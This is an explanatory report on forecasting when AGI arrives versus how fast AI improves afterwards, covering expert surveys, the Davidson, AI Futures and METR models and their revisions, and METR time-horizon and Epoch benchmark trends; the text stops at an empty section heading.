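# Evidence about when AGI arrives and evidence about how fast AI improves afterwards

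## What are the two estimates, and why can one move without the other?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Forecasters make two estimates about AGI. The first is its arrival date, which is when AI first reaches that level, and the second is takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves from then on. They usually express takeoff speed as the time between AGI and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at virtually everything. That usage goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

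Researchers have long asked about the two separately. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked AI experts to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then estimate how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Participants from a conference on AGI gave 15% and 90%, and a group of highly cited AI researchers gave 5% and 50%. Because respondents were told to assume that human-level AI would arrive, someone who expected AGI in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2200 could give the same answer.

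Much of the disagreement is now about what happens after AGI arrives. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk from AI nonetheless expect AGI very soon. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast-takeoff view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then needs only months, weeks or days to create technology that would have taken people centuries. On a slow-takeoff view, the same progress takes years because the feedback loop also has to run through the physical production of AI hardware. Sceptics expect automated science to speed up progress modestly, or just to keep it from stalling. People with any of these views can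 accept the same arrival date for AGI. But the first country to build it can probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, and can't if the sceptics are right.

### Which AGI, and which superintelligence?

Neither end of the takeoff interval has an agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, list eight rival definitions of AGI and its near relatives. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work at human level. Another requires it to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, another to automate AI research itself, and yet another to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice can matter enormously. In a large survey of AI researchers that they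 cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. (The two sound close to the same thing, so the 69-year gap is also a warning about how much the wording of a question affects the answer.)

Definitions of superintelligence also vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, puts AGI at roughly the level of the median human. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms large collectives of experts, at least tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. That group often measures takeoff from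 the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecast of a "two-year" takeoff therefore means little unless the forecaster names the milestones at which it starts and ends.

### Capabilities and their effects on the economy

A system can exist for some time before it changes much outside the company that built it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists somewhere, then firms build it into widely used products and workflows, then it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads much faster than electric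 motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch), so electrification is a poor guide to how long the lag for AI will be, but some lag seems likely.

Takeoff speed usually refers to how fast AI's capabilities improve. The growth of AI's effects on output, employment and technology is better called economic takeoff, and it can proceed quite differently. On the fast view that Planned Obsolescence describes, physical technology hardly improves while AI is rewriting its own software, and the visible change comes afterwards, all at once. Ordinary growth figures during those months would be compatible with an extremely fast capabilities takeoff. We would also expect them if AGI turned out to be what some call a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Economic statistics are therefore fairly good evidence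 about economic takeoff but, for a while at least, poor evidence about capabilities takeoff.

### Effective compute and the feedback loop

Most quantitative arguments about takeoff use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Genewein and colleagues write that better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computation, it doubles its effective compute without buying any chips.

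This makes possible a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI systems do AI research that produces more capable or more efficient AI systems. The same chips can then run a larger or better research workforce, which produces the next improvement. They focus on software because the loop is quick there. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

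But each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. Economists measure the balance between these effects with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the added researchers just make up for the added difficulty, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, while below 1 each takes longer and progress slows. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far AI would improve first.

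### A stylised example

Suppose capability can be measured by a single number and AGI is six doublings away. Each doubling takes five months, so AGI arrives in month 30. AI then takes over the research. The first doubling after AGI also takes five months, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. Assume superintelligence is ten doublings beyond AGI, about a thousandfold increase.

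| Length of each later doubling, relative to the last | AGI arrives | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | month 30 | about 20 days | about 22 months |
| the same | month 30 | 5 months | 50 months |
| 1.25 times | month 30 | about 37 months | about 166 months |

Superintelligence follows AGI by less than two years in the top row and by nearly fourteen years in the bottom row, even though the AGI arrival date and all the earlier data points are the same. A forecaster who studied the whole record in month 30 would see six equal steps and could not tell which row's outcome would follow.

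(The top row can't continue for ever. With a multiple of 0.8 the total time approaches 25 months however many doublings one adds, which would mean unlimited progress by that date. The multiple has to rise at some point.)

Serious published estimates fall on both sides of 1, so they disagree about whether progress speeds up or slows down. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The case assumes that neither computing power nor data limits progress. In the AI Futures Project's median case from December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, though the doublings got shorter in 38% of its simulations. The group was tracking a similar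 but not identical quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, and it counted only gains in research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. Growth in the chip supply and better automated coding make takeoff in the full model faster than that 20% suggests.

### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation informs an estimate only if it is more probable under one answer than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability if one answer is true by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 should leave the odds between the two answers unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more the odds should shift.

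Suppose that in the example the next doubling arrives on schedule, after five months. This is more probable if the trend will hold than if it is about to stall, so the likelihood ratio is above 1 and an early arrival date becomes more credible. But an on-time doubling is equally probable under the 0.8 row and the 1.25 row. The likelihood ratio between those rows is 1, so the doubling gives no reason to favor either view of takeoff, however impressive the new model is.

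The takeoff estimate can also change while the arrival estimate hardly moves. In 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to reflect that a developer must train an AI model before benefiting from most software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the forecast. In the same update, the group's arrival dates hardly moved and, if anything, became slightly earlier. The takeoff estimate changed because of an argument about how takeoff works, not a new measurement of it. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasting model's developers, had expected little empirical evidence about takeoff in the coming year. He thought disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better parameter values, although he still wanted those. By contrast, he listed several observations that would change his mind about arrival, including benchmark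 trends and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

### How evidence about one estimate leaks into the other

Evidence about one estimate can also change the other, although the example keeps them completely separate. This can happen because AGI's arrival date and the speed of later improvement have causes in common, because AI already does part of AI research before AGI, and because forecasters choose where takeoff begins.

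Some causes affect both estimates. If software research turns out to be easier than expected, every doubling in the example might take four months instead of five. Arrival would then move from month 30 to month 24, and takeoff would shorten from about 22 months to 18 in the top row and from about 166 to 133 in the bottom one. Those reductions in takeoff are small compared with the gap between the rows. The link is stronger in the AI Futures Project's more detailed simulations. In the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Doublings shrank at least that steeply in 17% of all the detailed simulations, and in 35% of those where AI reached superhuman coding ability in 2027. Part of that correlation comes from the developers' assumption that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste.

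Forecasters disagree about whether a later AGI would bring a slower or a faster takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* expects a slower one if fully automated research comes late, say in 2045. Kokotajlo's model does too, but he has doubts about that result, because so many chips would have accumulated by then that takeoff might be extremely fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which sets short or long timelines against slow or fast takeoff in a two-by-two matrix. He thought short timelines more likely to bring a slow takeoff because they leave less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that a newly invented AI could use at once. Some readers replied that if AGI came very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to scale up their computing, which also looks like a large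 overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds a political reason for Altman's pairing, which is that an agreement to go slowly through takeoff should be easier now, with only a handful of leading laboratories, than later. These arguments have little measurement behind them. A forecaster whose arrival date has moved by three years therefore needs a separate, specific reason to change the takeoff estimate, and it isn't obvious in which direction it should change.

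Partial automation of research is probably the more useful link between the two estimates. The feedback loop starts gradually, rather than switching on at arrival as in the example. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. If the loop is strong, we should see doublings shorten somewhat before AGI, which would also bring the arrival date forward. But this would be weak evidence of the loop's strength, because a growing supply of chips can also shorten doublings, and human researchers still slow a process that AI has only partly taken over.

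*Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, a more gradual takeoff means an earlier arrival, because weaker systems will have been helping with the research for longer. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead associates slower takeoff with longer timelines. The two claims are compatible because the first holds the difficulty of AGI fixed and the second leaves it open. If AI progress is simply hard, both arrival and takeoff will probably be slow.

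A forecaster can change both estimates by choosing a different milestone, without changing any belief about the world. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, separates "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If two forecasters share that view, the one who counts from minimal AGI will report an earlier arrival and a takeoff three to six years longer than the one who counts from full AGI. Cotra thinks this happens in practice, because people who expect AGI within a year or two disproportionately have a milder version in mind, which makes them seem to believe in a slower takeoff than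 they do.

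## What do forecasting models say each estimate depends on?

A forecasting model turns assumptions about AI research into dates. Changing one assumption shows whether it affects the forecast of when AGI arrives, how fast takeoff is, or both. This section covers three models in detail, and the later two each borrow from the one before. Tom Davidson published the first in 2023. The AI Futures Project published the second, which has 33 parameters, in December 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a version with eight parameters in February 2026.

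### Davidson's compute-centric framework

In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson uses "takeoff" to mean the period that starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. Takeoff in Bostrom's sense, which is the usual one, begins at about the point where Davidson's ends. Davidson estimates the time from AGI to superintelligence separately.

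The calculation starts with a training requirement, the amount of computation that would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms count as extra computation, and progress means that the combined total, called effective compute, rises towards the requirement. Davidson then estimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. His best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible.

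The time to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In Davidson's rough calculation, if people do all the research, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens that to about 12 years. Including AI's help with software research, chip design and the wider economy then shortens it to about five.

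That cut comes from feedback before AGI. If AI can do half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles their output per task. Plentiful AI labour on the automated half adds a further gain, but the human tasks still limit progress, so Davidson's best guess is that the total gain is at most eightfold. At 20% automation the gain is between 1.25 and about 2, and at 75% it is between 4 and 64. Because the gain rises this steeply, most of the acceleration comes late in the interval.

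Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameter values. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, and the median time from 20% to 100% was about three years. (The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.)

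Davidson found that his takeoff interval depends most on the training requirement and second most on the gap. A lower training requirement brings AGI sooner and tends to make takeoff faster, partly because the gap can't be larger than the distance left to AGI. With the training requirement held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, for the reason given in *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*. So even within one model, whether early arrival goes with fast or slow takeoff depends on which of these two numbers the forecaster is unsure about.

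Davidson's best guess is that getting from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year, though this was not his main focus. Human researchers were already doubling software efficiency about once a year. He expects AGI to multiply research labour more than tenfold, so the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. Whether that pace lasts depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and on how long researchers must wait for expensive experiments and for training runs that take months. Even a large error about the 20% milestone would not necessarily make these estimates wrong.

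### The AI Futures Model

Davidson based his training requirement on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project kept his feedback loop but replaced the brain comparisons with a benchmark trend, the growth in METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The first stage of the model ends with the Automated Coder. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the developers convert the time-horizon trend from calendar time into effective compute and extend it to the horizon they think full automation of coding requires. The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, given forecasts of chips and staff and the help that partly automated coding already gives to research.

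The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI whose research taste matches the top human researcher's. Faster coding lets a company implement experiments sooner but doesn't help it choose better ones, so the model tracks taste separately. The third stage, in which AI research no longer needs people, runs to superintelligence. It includes the arrival of Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its charts, so an interval it measures from the Automated Coder includes some time before AGI.

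The same equations run through all three stages. Kwa summarised them in the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December post's version on the forum LessWrong. Research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas. More of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other, so once coding labour is abundant, experiment compute becomes the main constraint. The growth rate of software efficiency (S) is research effort divided by S raised to the power β. The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

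These equations give a simple test for acceleration. Hold the stock of chips and the amount of coding labour fixed, and suppose that each doubling of effective compute raises research taste by m doublings. Research effort then grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate of software efficiency in proportion to S^(m − β). If m is larger than β, progress speeds up through better taste alone. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. (The returns to research effort, r, equal 1/β in this notation. The rule that progress accelerates when r is above 1 is the special case where m is 1, meaning that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort.)

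The developers' median values are about 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. With these values, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. This is the 20% lengthening in the project's median case. Raising m by a little over a quarter would turn the slowdown into an acceleration. That is a small change, and the developers had no direct measurement of m. They inferred it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other tasks.

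### Which assumptions move which estimate

According to Kwa's notes on the developers' sensitivity analysis, the two intervals depend on quite different factors. The time to the Automated Coder depends most on the current doubling time of time horizons, whether successive doublings get easier, and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Changing only the assumption about whether doublings get easier can move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049, as Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

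The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how much research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other assumptions can stretch it beyond six and a half years, including how much better top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, how much a company would slow down with a tenth of its experiment compute, and how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour. The 90% range for the speed with unlimited coding labour was 2 to 201 times normal.

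The second list includes no assumptions about time horizons, but a commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* noticed that changing one changed takeoff. In the model, superintelligence arrived 2.7 years after the Automated Coder if each doubling of the time horizon took 90% as long as the last, and more than four years after it if all doublings took equally long.

Brendan Halstead, one of the model's developers, suspected that the assumption mattered only because it changed the date at which takeoff began. He tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to about 2040 in different ways:

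| What Halstead changed | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the time horizon get easier more slowly | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longer present doubling time | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longer required horizon, with smaller changes to the other two | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

The three routes to the same start date gave almost the same takeoff. Halstead's explanation was that the supply of chips grows more slowly by 2040, so a takeoff that starts then gets less help from new hardware. He later added that a higher requirement for the Automated Coder also changes how efficiently AI does coding work when takeoff starts, though he guessed that chips matter more. Either way, evidence about time horizons affects the takeoff estimate only indirectly, and a four-month shift in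 the arrival date should hardly change it.

Other assumptions directly affect both estimates, because AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. Partly automated coding raises experiment throughput, so software improves sooner and the Automated Coder arrives earlier. How much earlier depends on β, on the trade-off between coding labour and experiment compute, and on how many coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. β and the trade-off also affect takeoff, when AI automates much more of the work.

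When the project replaced its *AI 2027* model, it added diminishing returns to software research and assumed smaller speed-ups from early AI. Those two changes made its forecast for full coding automation about two years later. Research taste, by contrast, has little influence until late in the first stage, because in the model AI's taste counts only when it is better than that of the human researchers it replaces.

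### Where the developers depart from their model

When Eli Lifland, another of the developers, ran the model with his own parameters, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. His considered forecast was mid 2032. He added time because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes, as its predecessor had, and because shortages of training data might slow progress more than they do in the model. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident of an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085.

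Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff forecast in the opposite direction, raising from 43% to 60% the chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which could matter a great deal within a year or two of the Automated Coder. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour will choose research that needs fewer experiments. He thought that allowing for unknown mistakes in the model should make the takeoff forecast slower, just as it should make the arrival forecast later, but he gave the omissions more weight.

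Kwa reports that the median simulation with Lifland's parameters took five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, while Lifland's own median was two years. Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder and widened the range around it. He also shifted his forecast towards a faster takeoff, although he trusted the model less about takeoff than about arrival because so few people had studied what happens once AI does the research.

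Lifland pushed arrival later and takeoff faster at the same time, since different factors can affect each. A shortage of training data can delay the Automated Coder regardless of what happens afterwards, and automated chip factories can speed up takeoff without having helped to start it. In the model's simulations, the two estimates are correlated only through the causes that the developers chose to include.

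### Objections and replies

Readers first objected to the number of parameters, which means a newcomer has to trust whoever chose them. The developers replied that some parameters matter far more than others. Their website has sliders for the five most influential ones and lets users switch some features off.

Relying on time horizons is a more serious problem. Nobody quite knows what it would mean for an AI to have a time horizon of several years, or how a given horizon translates into faster research. Lifland thought an Automated Coder might need a horizon of about 125 years. One commenter called even three years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding to make experiments and research taste the main constraints. Kokotajlo, who had set his own figure at three years, agreed that 125 was too long. Halstead answered that the model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute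 an Automated Coder needs, and that the team would have liked to use other methods too but ran out of time.

The most consequential dispute is over whether AI's time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. The developers argue that at some point it must, because they expect AI to eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time. When Kokotajlo assumed plain exponential growth and left his other parameters unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, five years later than with faster-than-exponential growth. When he also used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, it arrived in 2030.

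One commenter accepted that time horizons will probably grow this way but denied that this should bring the Automated Coder forward. The argument about infinity is about how the time-horizon scale relates to capability. If the scale stretches at the top, AI will reach a three-year horizon with less effective compute than an exponential trend implies, but replacing human programmers will take as much effective compute as before. A developer replied that a very long time horizon is direct evidence that an AI can replace programmers. That is a fair answer if we know how long the horizon must be, but the developers' own estimates ranged from 3 to 125 years.

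Another commenter argued that the recent speed-up in AI progress was temporary. On this view, companies had rapidly scaled up methods such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a very low level of spending. These methods are much more expensive to scale than earlier ones, and companies could not keep increasing their spending at the same rate. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation too. Lifland had allowed for it by assuming a present doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend.

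These objections mainly concern arrival, but the model's treatment of research taste matters more for takeoff. In the model, a researcher about three standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, and AI's taste keeps rising along the same curve. The curve implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 50 times as good, which Kwa doubted. A developer replied that the full model has limits that flatten the curve at high levels, and that the curve is a good approximation around the human range. Takeoff depends largely on what happens above that range, so the reply leaves much of Kwa's doubt unresolved.

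Another objection is that taste may not be a general ability. Researchers acquire it by running experiments, and it becomes outdated as their field changes. If that is right, AI's taste can improve only as fast as companies can run experiments, and takeoff will probably be slower than in the model, though the date of the Automated Coder would hardly change.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted to know how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity affects its conclusions. His own model leaves out time horizons and research taste, and AI never automates quite all of AI research. It has two equations. The first gives the rate at which software efficiency improves:

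S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, which doubles their effective labour when f is 50% and multiplies it by 100 when f is 99%. But α is small, about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's range, so even a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.5, less than growth in computing power does.

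In the second equation, f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. The curve's steepness depends on a parameter that Kwa calls automation velocity. In the middle of his range for this parameter, automation rises from 50% to 73% when effective compute grows about 17-fold.

A rough calculation explains the arrival date. Kwa's middle values put automation at a little over a third in January 2026, and reaching 99% requires about two million times as much effective compute. If software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so automation reaches 99% in a little under six years. The full simulation, in which growth in staff and chips slows after 2029, gives a median date in 2032.

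Automation velocity and β have the largest effects on that date. Automation velocity has a large effect because, across Kwa's range for it, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% automation varies from about a thousandfold to more than 200 million-fold. Even so, Kwa thinks that unless AI progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down, the date would fall after 2036 only if both parameters were unfavourable.

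METR presents this as a model of arrival only. It leaves out research taste, so it can't represent AI that chooses experiments better than any person could, and Kwa warns that takeoff could be faster than his simulations suggest. He still expects AI research output to be between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. Unlike the AI Futures Model, METR's model does not use time horizons, full automation or research taste, and it still gives an arrival date in the early 2030s. Forecasting the later part of takeoff, however, requires some assumption about taste.

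The two models' agreement on dates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share many guesses. Kwa took his parameter values from other forecasting models and from asking people. He also thought it was probably impossible to test his model against past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### What the revisions changed

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, so we can check whether the two estimates change separately. Its blog lists two forecast updates in 2026, in April and August, and no more by late November.

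| Revision | Automated Coder | From the Automated Coder onwards |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, compared with April 2025 | 3 to 5 years later | slower |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029 to mid 2028; Lifland: early 2032 to mid 2030 | almost unchanged |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slower, because of a change to the model |

In December 2025 the developers moved their arrival estimate later and their takeoff estimate slower, in both cases mainly because of changes to their modelling. Weaker early automation added two years to the arrival estimate. Slower growth in chips and staff, treating experiment compute as a separate input, and updated parameter values, mostly for time horizons, each added about a year. Takeoff slowed mainly because the developers had a new way of estimating how fast research taste improves. Because the main reasons differed, this update doesn't show that the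 two estimates always move together.

The April revision in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the clearest case of the arrival estimate changing while the takeoff estimate barely did. After METR released a new version of its time-horizon measurements and new models continued the fast trend, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the sensitivity analysis, these assumptions affect the arrival estimate most. The medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier, roughly as far as those for the Automated Coder, so the interval between the two stayed about the same. The only change to takeoff was a minor adjustment to Kokotajlo's parameters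 that made it slightly faster.

In August the developers responded to the criticism of time horizons by calling the measure's weaknesses "huge" and adding two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simplest version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. None of the three parameters describes what happens afterwards, so measuring any of them better would not help this method estimate takeoff.

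All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for each, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that these people might have unconsciously favored their existing views. Readers also doubted the new methods because revenue can grow when companies sell more of their existing products, and programmers could become many times faster and still be needed. A developer answered the second objection by predicting a continuous transition in which AI does a growing share of the coding until it does all of it.

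The August changes to takeoff had separate causes, mainly a new allowance for the time it takes to train a model, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, suspected there were other such delays not yet discovered. He therefore gave a 25% chance that some obstacle would make takeoff from the Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months. He also limited how long takeoff could last in many of his simulations, to account for AI's help with making chips.

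Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have not converged. A reader pointed this out in the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), and one of the developers admitted that it was causing "angst". Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and most of their evidence, so their disagreement comes largely from parameter values and judgement.

One piece of new evidence did affect takeoff directly. Unpublished tests of AI systems' research taste by P-Zero Research, a new AI research organisation, led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves. This pushed towards a faster takeoff, while training time pushed towards a slower one. Halstead applied the same results to arrival, reasoning that if AI is closer to human-level research taste than the team had thought, it is probably closer to human-level coding too.

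## What do benchmark trends tell us?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Forecasters estimating when AGI will arrive rely mainly on two measures built from benchmarks. One is METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Model uses, and the other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is:

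P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended. It also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

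In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first four rows below come from that update. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
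| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The doubling time depends on the starting year. In METR's January figures, it is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. It also depends somewhat on the tasks, since the old task suite gave 109 days from 2024.

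The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. (A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling even that error would shift a forecast by only five months.)

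The intervals in the table widen because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR noted in March 2026 that none took longer than 30 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data would have cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities.

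In November, METR replaced the suite with one that has much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results as reported by The Information: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

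### How Epoch AI builds its index

Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 37 benchmarks. A statistical model uses all the scores to estimate one number for each AI model's capability and another for each benchmark's difficulty. An AI model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Two AI models can be placed on the same scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale partly by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

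Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best overall score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch AI later gave Astra 169, so a revision to one model's score can equal more than two months of the trend. The overall score also hides differences that matter for AI research. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it a week later.

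### From 16 hours to a working year

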